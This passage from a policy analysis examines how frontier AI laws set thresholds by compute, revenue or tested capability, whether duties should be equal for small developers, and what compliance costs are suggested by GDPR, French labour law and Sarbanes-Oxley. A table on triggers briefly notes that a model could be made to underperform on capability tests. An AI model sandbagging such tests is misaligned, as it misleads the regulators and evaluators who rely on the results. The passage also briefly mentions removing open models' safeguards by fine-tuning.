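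A large company must pay for tests and reports even if its model endangers nobody. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept that cost, because a company spending $2 billion a year on research may have something more dangerous in training, and in their view the public should learn about it early. The cost is also small for such a company. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 1% of the research budget. Anthropic's clause also refers to "AI models" without requiring them to be general-purpose, so a large firm could come under the rules by training a very big model for making videos.

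How often a size test misses developers with dangerous abilities depends on how long those abilities remain expensive to produce. If only firms spending billions can produce them, the test misses little. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". A size test will miss more of these actors as their number grows.

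### Whether it matters that incumbents drew the line

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Baker had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he had ever said so. Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited exemptions based on revenue or training cost, and a testing process that would be more rigorous for frontier models. He also favours limiting the pace of the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up.

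The first part of this defence is mostly right, though Amodei overstated it. He wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its revenue threshold, but smaller frontier developers still have the lighter duties. His point about pace holds only until a challenger reaches the frontier. The challenger could close the gap while the leaders slowed down, but it would then face the same limit. The leaders would lose some of their advantage but become harder to overtake.

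A size threshold helps rivals most while they are small. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year by August, 130 times the $500 million in its scope clause. A fixed compliance cost of $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a firm at the threshold but less than 0.01% for Anthropic. Evidence from other industries could show whether firms hold back to avoid crossing such thresholds. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules, because building better models takes ever more computing power, which suggests that the market would not be open without the rules either.

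Critics have reason to look closely at Anthropic's proposals because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the firm offering to help set the pace is currently winning the race. But an incumbent trying to shut out rivals would normally want the rules to reach small firms, and Anthropic raised its proposed revenue threshold, which would exempt more of them. The case for a size test also doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Ball and Ramakrishnan published their $1 billion example on the same day in July 2025 as Anthropic published its own, and gave much fuller reasons.

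The wording also weakens Sacks's prediction that Anthropic's draft bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill has a $500 million revenue test as well as the 10^25 FLOP threshold he attacked. If a developer must meet both, as in the June framework, cheaper computing alone will not bring a small firm under the bill, because the firm would also have to pass the revenue test. AI revenue can grow quickly, though, and Anthropic's revenue pace rose more than sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026.

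Incumbents may gain more from weak duties than from wide coverage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is weak and reads as though business interests had won out over safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar pattern in the states, where the strictest bills failed and the ones that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Rules like these would do little to keep small rivals out, but the public would get less protection from the few companies the rules were meant to bind.

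## The case for equal duties at equal capability

Supporters of symmetric thresholds argue that duties should follow capability, because a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whoever built the model. They think it is wrong in principle for a size test to exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. If the cost of compliance would drive out small firms, they say, the public should help those firms pay it rather than exempt them.

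### Why duties would follow capability

The argument starts from the premise that harm depends on what a model can do. The state laws define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, none of which depends on the developer's revenue. A large customer base does matter for everyday harms, because a model with 100 million users gives bad medical advice more often than one with 10,000, but a biological attack needs only one capable user. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the state's expert working group, partly supports this reasoning. It suggests that legislators who want to discourage misuse of abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses may do well to classify developers by their models' results in tests of those abilities.

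Amodei points out that the danger of misuse depends both on a model's capability and on what safeguards the developer adds and how the developer tests them. This is a reason to require safeguards from every developer with a dangerous model, including small ones.

The next premise is that small firms can reach high capability. One way is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to give similar ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce comparable capabilities with much less computing, possibly below the legal thresholds. Another way is to fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. If the original run cost $100 million, fine-tuning would usually cost under $1 million. New York's law at first covered distilled models,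 but the March 2026 amendments removed them, as Maldonado notes.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a mathematical model of AI progress to make a broader prediction that developers with little capital could eventually match leading models, because each further increase in computing brings a smaller improvement. This is a theoretical result, and new training methods could overturn it. Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so a large developer will usually have a new dangerous ability first. Leading developers can also try to prevent copying, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for channels for them to report distillation attacks to a government agency. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for abilities that leading models have had for a year or two than for the newest ones.

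If small firms can build dangerous models, exempting them leaves some dangerous models outside the rules. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models. Without duties, each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the duties would cut this to 0.1%. If all ten have duties, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year. If five are exempt because they are small, it is about 5.4%, and the exempt firms account for most of it. The figures are illustrative, and the difference would be smaller if the exempt firms took precautions voluntarily.

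Exemptions may also encourage developers to move risky work to organizations the rules don't cover. The American state laws count affiliates' revenue, so setting up a subsidiary would not help a large firm. But the firm could fund a start-up it doesn't control, or its researchers could leave and continue a risky project elsewhere. The incentive is clear, but the laws are too new for good evidence of how often developers will act on it.

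The case for public support also depends on the premise that competition is worth paying for. Someone who cared only about safety could impose equal duties and accept that some small firms would leave the market.

### Whom the proposals would bind

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects that current laws can apply different rules to models with identical capabilities. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with the private sector to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would update the definition as the technology advances. A small firm whose model met the definition would presumably be covered, but Maldonado doesn't discuss developer size or subsidies. Congress could adopt her definition and still reserve the heaviest duties for firms with high revenue.

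Her proposal also leaves open whether "frontier" is a relative or an absolute standard. She wants the category to stay small as technology advances, and cites the EU's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. Under a purely relative standard, a model that can help someone build a biological weapon would leave the category once enough better models existed, even though it would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved. The argument for equal duties requires an absolute standard, under which the number of covered models could grow.

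The campaign group ControlAI proposes a much stricter system. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any developer training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, roughly the peak output of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips.
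- An application licence for anyone building on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability.

ControlAI's proposal includes no exemption for small firms and no subsidy. Its training licence treats developers of all sizes equally, but computing power triggers it, so it would also cover harmless large models. Some bans would also apply below the threshold. For example, nobody could develop a system without a safety case, a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. A developer that broke a ban could lose its licences and AI systems and face prosecution. This severity reflects the aim of the group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, which is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

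A bill in Congress that lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 takes a similar approach (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The department's secretary would define that term and could move the threshold over time, so nobody can yet tell which small developers would need a permit.

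Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 offers five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined administrative process.
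- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Amodei had suggested two methods in September: limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes his proposal that the government block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without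 corresponding improvements in safety and security". Parekh says the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train. OpenAI's leaders endorsed similar thresholds the same day, but gave the government no role in enforcing them.

The scope of Amodei's principles is unclear. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reads them as applying to "all frontier AI companies", and none of the five as Stanton lists them mentions revenue or spending. But Anthropic's June framework had tests for both, and Amodei may intend to keep them. His reasoning points towards dropping them. He argues that "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if the others behave safely, and that company could be small. His earlier concern for small firms does not settle the matter, because Lawfare describes it as a concern for companies not operating at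 the frontier, most of which a symmetric threshold would exempt anyway.

The table applies the three proposals to some of the hypothetical developers from the comparison of size tests. It assumes that regulators can identify dangerous abilities correctly, which is disputed.

| Developer | Maldonado | ControlAI | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous start-up spending $400 million, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered, unless Congress keeps a size test | Needs a training licence | Covered, unless he keeps the June size tests |
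| Dangerous start-up spending $1.2 billion, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Covered, unless Congress keeps a size test | No training licence, but the bans apply | Covered if "frontier" depends on capability |
| Harmless large company, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Needs a training licence | Probably assessed and tested, but not blocked |

### Equal duties, equal cost and equal burden

Equal duties, equal costs and equal burdens are easy to confuse. Developers have equal duties if the law requires the same things of them, equal costs if they spend the same amount on compliance, and equal burdens if they spend the same share of their revenue on it.

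Suppose two developers have equally capable models and must run the same tests. One has $10 billion in revenue, its own testing team and secure computing, so the tests cost it $4 million. The other has $100 million in revenue and must hire specialists and rent a secure facility, so it pays $6 million. The smaller firm pays 50% more, and its cost as a share of revenue is 150 times the larger firm's (6% compared with 0.04%). A $2 million subsidy would make the costs equal, but the smaller firm's share would still be 100 times as large. To make the shares equal, the public would have to pay $5.96 million of the smaller firm's $6 million bill.

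Equal burdens are probably too ambitious a goal. If burdens were equalized as a share of revenue, a start-up with no revenue would pay nothing, even if the tests would cost only 1.5% of its $400 million annual budget. A more modest goal is to keep compliance costs from determining whether a capable firm enters the market.

Without some subsidy, equal duties can still entrench the largest developers. Suppose a smaller firm could improve its model enough to cross the threshold, and expects the improvement to add $5 million in profit before testing costs. If the required tests cost $6 million, the firm will stay below the threshold. A larger firm that expects $500 million from a similar improvement will go ahead despite facing the same bill, and will have one fewer rival at the frontier. Any subsidy above $1 million would make the smaller firm's improvement profitable, but equalising the burdens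 would take far more.

Paying for small developers' tests would not remove every disadvantage they face. They may also have to protect their models from theft, monitor users and wait for a decision. Under Amodei's last principle, safety and security must improve as capability rises, which could cost a small firm more than the tests. Maldonado and ControlAI do not propose support for any of these costs. Anthropic wants governments and industry to make sure that independent evaluators have funding, which would help small developers if it lowered the fees they pay. Whether taxpayers or large developers should pay for this is a separate question.

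### Small laboratories and open weights

The most serious worry about equal duties is that they could end frontier work at small firms and the release of open-weight models. Critics already suspect that this is the purpose. After Amodei's September essay, Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Subsidies could address much of the concern about small firms, but they would help open-weight developers less, because those developers may be unable to meet some duties however much funding they have. ControlAI, for example, would require applicants for a training licence to have procedures for shutting down a dangerous system, which an open-weight developer cannot do for copies already downloaded. Amodei's requirement for matching safeguards raises a similar difficulty, because users can often remove an open model's safeguards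 by fine-tuning it.

Supporters can reply that a threshold set at truly dangerous abilities would exempt most small and open developers, and could free some of them from duties that a compute threshold would impose. However, a developer near the threshold would still have to show whether its system crossed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. Some small firms would therefore have to pay for tests to prove they were exempt, unless cheap screening tests could settle the clear cases.

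Supporters can also accept that the rule would prevent some open releases. They would say the rule is meant to prevent the irreversible release of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon. This argument is persuasive when the model would give the public a new ability, but weaker when people can already download an equally capable model, because blocking another one adds little safety and still removes a competitor. If frontier abilities spread as widely as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts, regulators would need far more capacity to monitor developers, or would have to find something else to regulate.

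Some evidence suggests that smaller developers can work with capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including Magic and Cohere, which are much smaller than Google or Microsoft. Every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. But a company that writes its own policy chooses how much testing to do, so this does not show that small firms could afford tests designed by a regulator.

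Regulators could also lower compliance costs for firms that build similar models after the leaders do. The Institute for Law & AI points to generic drugs, which receive a less rigorous review in the United States if the manufacturer shows that they are sufficiently similar to an approved drug. A developer could reuse earlier test results if it showed that its model was similar to one that regulators had already examined. The comparison works less well for distilled models. A smaller model may gain a larger one's abilities without its safeguards, so the developer would still have to test the safeguards separately.

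## Do compliance costs protect incumbents? The evidence

Whether small developers need exemptions or subsidies depends on how much compliance costs hold them back. Nobody can yet measure this for frontier AI, because the oldest state law has been in force for less than a year and applies to only a handful of companies. The closest evidence comes from privacy, labour and securities law. Economists have found that rules in all three fields changed how firms behaved, but the largest estimates are the most disputed.

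### Privacy law and the choice of suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how firms may process personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on web technology vendors, which supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site used.

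One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The fixed cost of compliance may not explain this result. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have thought large vendors offered better products or carried less legal risk.

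Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher in December. It is hard to tell whether the effect faded. Vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, so ordinary growth could have hidden a lasting loss. Because the law affected websites worldwide, Johnson and colleagues also had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have stopped worrying about the rule.

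The American state laws put their duties on AI developers, so a bank choosing a model has little reason to think as the websites did and buy from the developer with the largest legal department. Licensing would give customers more reason to prefer incumbents, because a developer that lost its licence might have to withdraw a product they relied on.

### Privacy law and small app developers

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report a much larger estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the entry rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. Using an economic model of the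 app market, they estimated that the lower entry rate would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of these apps. It began purging outdated apps in 2018 and had also been tightening its review process. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although the law applied there too. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and concluded that the timing did not fit, but the Oxford researchers think they overlooked the purge.

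The comparison with Apple is strong, though not decisive, evidence against attributing the whole drop to the GDPR. Apple already charged developers $99 a year and regularly removed outdated apps, so it probably had fewer marginal apps to lose. An October 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues also suggests the law had some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably drove out some small developers, but the estimate of a third is likely too high.

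This evidence applies better to people who adapt existing AI models than to companies that train frontier models. Many apps earn so little that a few days of legal work can make them unprofitable. The GDPR also reduced what developers could earn from advertising, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework does not directly reduce a model's revenue.

### How bunching reveals the cost of a threshold

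When a rule applies only above a certain size, some firms may stay just below that size to avoid it. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching and can use it to estimate the rule's cost without relying on what companies say about their expenses.

Suppose a rule applies to firms with at least $500 million in revenue. Without the rule, there would be two firms in every $10 million band around that line. After the rule takes effect, ten extra firms appear just below the line. They would normally have filled five bands, so they would otherwise have earned between $500 million and $550 million. The largest of them gave up about $50 million in revenue. If its profit on that revenue would have been 20%, it gave up $10 million to avoid the rule. Slightly larger firms did not think this was worthwhile, so the rule must cost a firm of this size about $10 million a year. In general:

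cost of the rule ≈ profit margin × (extra firms below the line ÷ normal number of firms per dollar of revenue)

The result is a net cost. It includes burdens that accounts don't show, such as revealing information to competitors, and subtracts any benefit of compliance. The calculation also assumes that the firms really are smaller than they would have been without the rule. If they can underreport their size at almost no expense, even a rule that costs little to comply with can produce a lot of bunching.

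### French firms at 50 employees

That assumption is central to a dispute about France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the welfare loss at 3.4% of GDP when wages do not fall easily, as in France, and at 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

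Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked the size firms declared on their tax returns against payroll records. The tax returns have a large spike at 49 employees, but the payroll records have none. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms also seemed to follow the law according to their declared size. Once it passed 49, the share with an active works council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25% to 60%. Many firms had apparently avoided the duties by under-reporting their size rather than by staying small. If so, the 3.4% figure is probably too high, since the method assumes that firms above the threshold comply.

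False reporting would be riskier for an AI developer. California's penalties cover false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025), and frontier developers are few enough for officials to examine each one. Revenue is also easier to check than training compute, which a developer has to add up across its original training run and later fine-tuning.

Garicano and colleagues also estimated that workers lost the most and large firms somewhat less, while small firms were the main winners, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Exempting small firms from a costly rule can give them an advantage over larger rivals, but it may also discourage them from growing large enough to challenge those rivals.

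### American firms below the audit line

The closest parallel to AI audits is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(b) of the act requires an outside auditor to check management's assessment of the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate. Companies are generally exempt if their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, is below $75 million.

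Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected public float figures from company filings for 1993 to 2015. He found no bunching below $75 million before the Act and a modest amount afterwards, nearly all of it between 2003 and 2009. He warns that one cannot infer the cost of compliance from the amount of bunching alone, because nobody can observe what it costs a firm to manage its float, but he thinks the results cast doubt on claims that the burden is large.

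In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) tried to fill that gap by studying three thresholds, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They found that firms bunched at each threshold while its rule was in force, but not before or after. Firms near the thresholds mainly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations. The researchers therefore used earlier estimates of the cost of carrying too much debt to estimate the cost of avoiding the rules. They concluded that the disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, counting all future years.

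That is a substantial cost, but it explains little of the fall in the number of companies going public. In a sample of 21,066 firms with venture capital backing, the chance of going public in a given year averaged 0.95% after 2000. Removing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised it only to 0.96%, because many of these firms were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the estimated regulatory costs would have raised it to 1.4%, an increase of almost half, but this accounts for only 7.4% of the decline since before 2000. Columbia Business School describes a later version of the study, with very similar figures, and points to the growth of private funding as a more likely cause. A rule can therefore discourage some entrants without being the main reason a market has few of them.

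Direct data on fees suggest a smaller cost for the audit alone. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 96 companies for 2019 to 2023. The median company paid $219,000 (13%) more in audit fees in the year it lost its exemption, and fees then levelled off. The sample was too small to represent all public companies, and audit fees exclude the time of a company's own staff. Studies GAO reviewed found that total compliance costs were higher for large companies but took a bigger share of small companies' assets.

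AI audits will probably cost more than financial audits at first, because AI auditing is not yet an established profession and has few accepted standards. Those costs may later fall. The accounting oversight board revised its audit standard in 2007 to remove procedures it considered unnecessary, and by 2013 audit costs had fallen for companies of all sizes. This may help explain why bunching at $75 million faded.

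Developers seem unlikely to bunch below the $500 million revenue line in the AI laws, because successful AI companies grow quickly. A developer about to grow from $400 million to $1.2 billion in revenue would have to give up $700 million in sales to avoid duties that might cost a few million. Bunching below 10^26 FLOP is more plausible, because a developer planning a training run slightly above that line could shorten it a little and would probably lose very little capability.

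### What AI compliance might cost

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted the European Union to regulate them more strictly. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that complying with a draft of the rules would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model, across models of different sizes. The estimate covers five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

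| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while compliance costs grow 1.7-fold. By this estimate, compliance costs are mostly fixed, as critics of licensing argue, but they are also small.

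Several of The Future Society's assumptions may understate the cost for a new entrant. It assumed that every developer already had a team looking for dangerous behaviour in its models, which a start-up may not have. It did not price delay, incident reporting or protection against theft. Its investment figures include chips that a developer could reuse for its next model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at 10^25 FLOP at only tens of millions of euros. If the true figure were €30 million, the same compliance cost would be 3.3% of the investment instead of 0.42%. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* reviews earlier arguments about the Act, but these concerned businesses that provide or use AI systems in general, so they offer little evidence about training a frontier model.

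*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute and opposed the bill, got these figures by asking several AI models to read it and estimate the time needed. At $148 an hour, a rate he cites elsewhere for cybersecurity consultants, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000, excluding an outside auditor's fee and the computing needed for tests. The version of the bill he used also required third-party audits, which the legislature later dropped. Rinehart treats the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the cost is.

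Official estimates are not much more reliable. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates from the department's figures that each company would need 333 hours a year if the rule covered 15 companies. Industry groups said this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Such groups have a reason to exaggerate, but agencies make large mistakes too. In 2018 the GAO reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 deals with costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

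None of these estimates covers the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028. If that audit cost ten times the rise in audit fees that the GAO measured, a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold would pay about $2.2 million, or 0.4% of its revenue.

### Training cost as a barrier to entry

Training a frontier model costs far more than any of these estimates. Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) calls high fixed training costs the main barrier to entering the AI market. A developer pays for training before it has any customers, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, so this cost favours large firms in the same way as a fixed compliance cost. Bruegel cites a computing system that Meta was reportedly building with 350,000 Nvidia chips at around $30,000 each, a total of more than $10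 billion. Start-ups that cannot afford such systems often give a large technology company access to their models in exchange for computing power.

These figures are more than two years old, but the gap has probably not closed. Sacks has said the leading models use about 100 times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If training at that threshold cost €20 million in 2024, training a leading model would cost €2 billion at the same prices, or €1 billion if computing has since become half as expensive. The Future Society's highest compliance estimate, €1.4 million, is about 0.1% of the lower figure. Even if the true cost of compliance were ten times that estimate, it would add little to the cost of entering at the frontier.

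*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes how large firms can also use their control of computing, data, existing models and distribution to disadvantage rivals. A start-up with an excellent model may therefore struggle to reach customers whatever the safety rules require, and cutting a $1 million compliance bill would not solve that problem.

Compliance costs could matter much more for projects behind the frontier. Fine-tuning an existing model can cost less than $1 million, so tests costing €0.8 million could nearly double the cost of the project. Laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP exempt most such projects, provided the original model was also below the threshold. A capability threshold would cover any project whose model proved dangerous enough. The evidence therefore supports subsidies or exemptions for small developers more strongly under a capability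 threshold than under the current state laws.

Delay could also be expensive at any level. In the earlier example, a six-month wait for a licence would cost the start-up $60 million, far more than any of the estimates for paperwork and testing. Those estimates are reassuring about disclosure and audits, but much less so about licensing.

### Can rules help new entrants?

Rules can also help small firms compete. An unknown developer might use an independent audit to convince customers that its model is safe, and a government might buy only from developers that had passed one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that, once the state's law takes effect, large frontier developers will have to state in their transparency reports to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A small developer could publish the same information voluntarily.

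Companies bunched just below the threshold for Sarbanes-Oxley audits, which Ewens and colleagues interpret as a sign that the costs outweighed benefits such as cheaper capital. If an audit had improved a company's reputation by more than it cost, the company would have had no reason to stay below the threshold. Audits may still give investors useful information. In the GAO's sample of 100 corrections to company accounts, 73% of the exempt companies reported weak financial controls, compared with 59% of the companies subject to the audit. But exempt companies are smaller, which could explain the difference.

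While websites dropped other vendors after the GDPR, their use of vendors that helped with privacy compliance more than doubled. AI rules could similarly create a market for new testing and auditing companies. That would help small model developers only indirectly, for example if competition among auditors lowered fees. The GDPR study also suggests that a certificate from a trusted auditor could help small suppliers if customers choose large ones because they cannot tell whether a small one complies with the law. Nobody has tested this for frontier AI, and the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away.

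The best evidence that government action can open a market comes from antitrust. In 1956, a settlement with the US government forced AT&T, the dominant telephone company, to license more than 7,800 patents without charge. Corrigan reports that economists found a 15% increase in later inventions building on this technology outside telecommunications, with small and medium-sized companies producing a significant share of the new patents. The settlement gave smaller firms something valuable that the incumbent had controlled. A safety rule that only requires the incumbent to publish a risk report does much less for smaller firms, although one that gave all developers access to good tests might help somewhat more.

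### The data that would settle the question

Most of the research on Sarbanes-Oxley depended on American public companies disclosing their float every year and on official records of their audit fees. The AI laws produce little comparable information. California will publish an annual summary of safety incidents from 2027, but McGuireWoods notes that the figures will be anonymous and combined, so researchers cannot use them to compare small developers with large ones. New York's register will record who owns each large frontier developer but not what the developer spends on compliance.

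New York could fill this gap without a new statute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the state's regulators can write rules, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature. A rule could require each developer to report its staff hours, testing costs and auditors' fees separately, along with its revenue and total research spending. Smaller frontier developers would need a much shorter form, or the reporting would itself become a burden.

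Researchers would learn most by following each developer as it crossed $500 million in revenue, as the GAO did with companies that lost their exemption. In Illinois, the audit duty begins at least 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, so researchers could measure its costs, research spending and pace of releases before and after. Comparing Illinois with California would reveal less, because the same companies sell in both states. To measure delay, researchers could compare each model's release dates in Europe and the United States, though privacy and copyright law also affect European launches.

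Standard bunching methods will not work on revenue for some time, because they need many firms and, as Columbia Business School notes, do not suit brand new rules. There are more models than developers, so a cluster of training runs just below 10^26 FLOP could appear sooner. To detect one, researchers would need the training compute of models on both sides of that threshold, including models from before 2026. The state laws do not require developers to publish this information.

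Researchers should also record which models businesses buy. If customers moved towards the largest developers soon after a new duty began and stayed with them, with prices and quality unchanged, that would be strong evidence of the effect Johnson and his co-authors found among websites. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers have less than a month left to collect baseline figures.

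## What should trigger the duties: compute, revenue or tested capability

A law can define which developers it covers by the computing power they use in training, by their revenue or spending, or by what their models do in tests. The choice affects competition as well as safety, because a trigger that is expensive to measure or hard to predict is hardest on small firms.

| Trigger | How well it tracks danger | Cost of measuring it | How a developer might avoid it | Can a developer know its status before training? |
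|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, and less well as methods improve | Low | Train more efficiently, or stop just short of the line | Yes, from its training plan |
| Revenue or spending | Poorly, because it describes the company and not the model | Low | Delay sales or spending | Usually, from its accounts and budget |
| Tested capability | Best, if the tests are good | High | Choose easy tests, or make the model underperform | No, it can only forecast |

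SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to consider some of these practical concerns when it reviews the law's definitions each year: how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how easily it can work this out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three favour compute or revenue over capability. But the department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a capability test adopted by Congress could change California's approach.

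### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate needs only two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words a model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

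6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. The research group Epoch AI gives a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25, for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of about this size.

The developer chooses both numbers before training, so it knows in advance which laws will apply. It could train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens before reaching the American threshold. A cloud provider can check the total compute from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training the example model would take 19,000 chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

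Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion for each token, training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

The formula also covers only the main training run, while California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) too. Heim and Koessler would exclude these, arguing that fine-tuning adds little to the total and that repeated counting would be a heavy burden because other companies often fine-tune the same model many times. But they wrote before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning for models that reason before answering, so excluding it now could miss a substantial part of the training.

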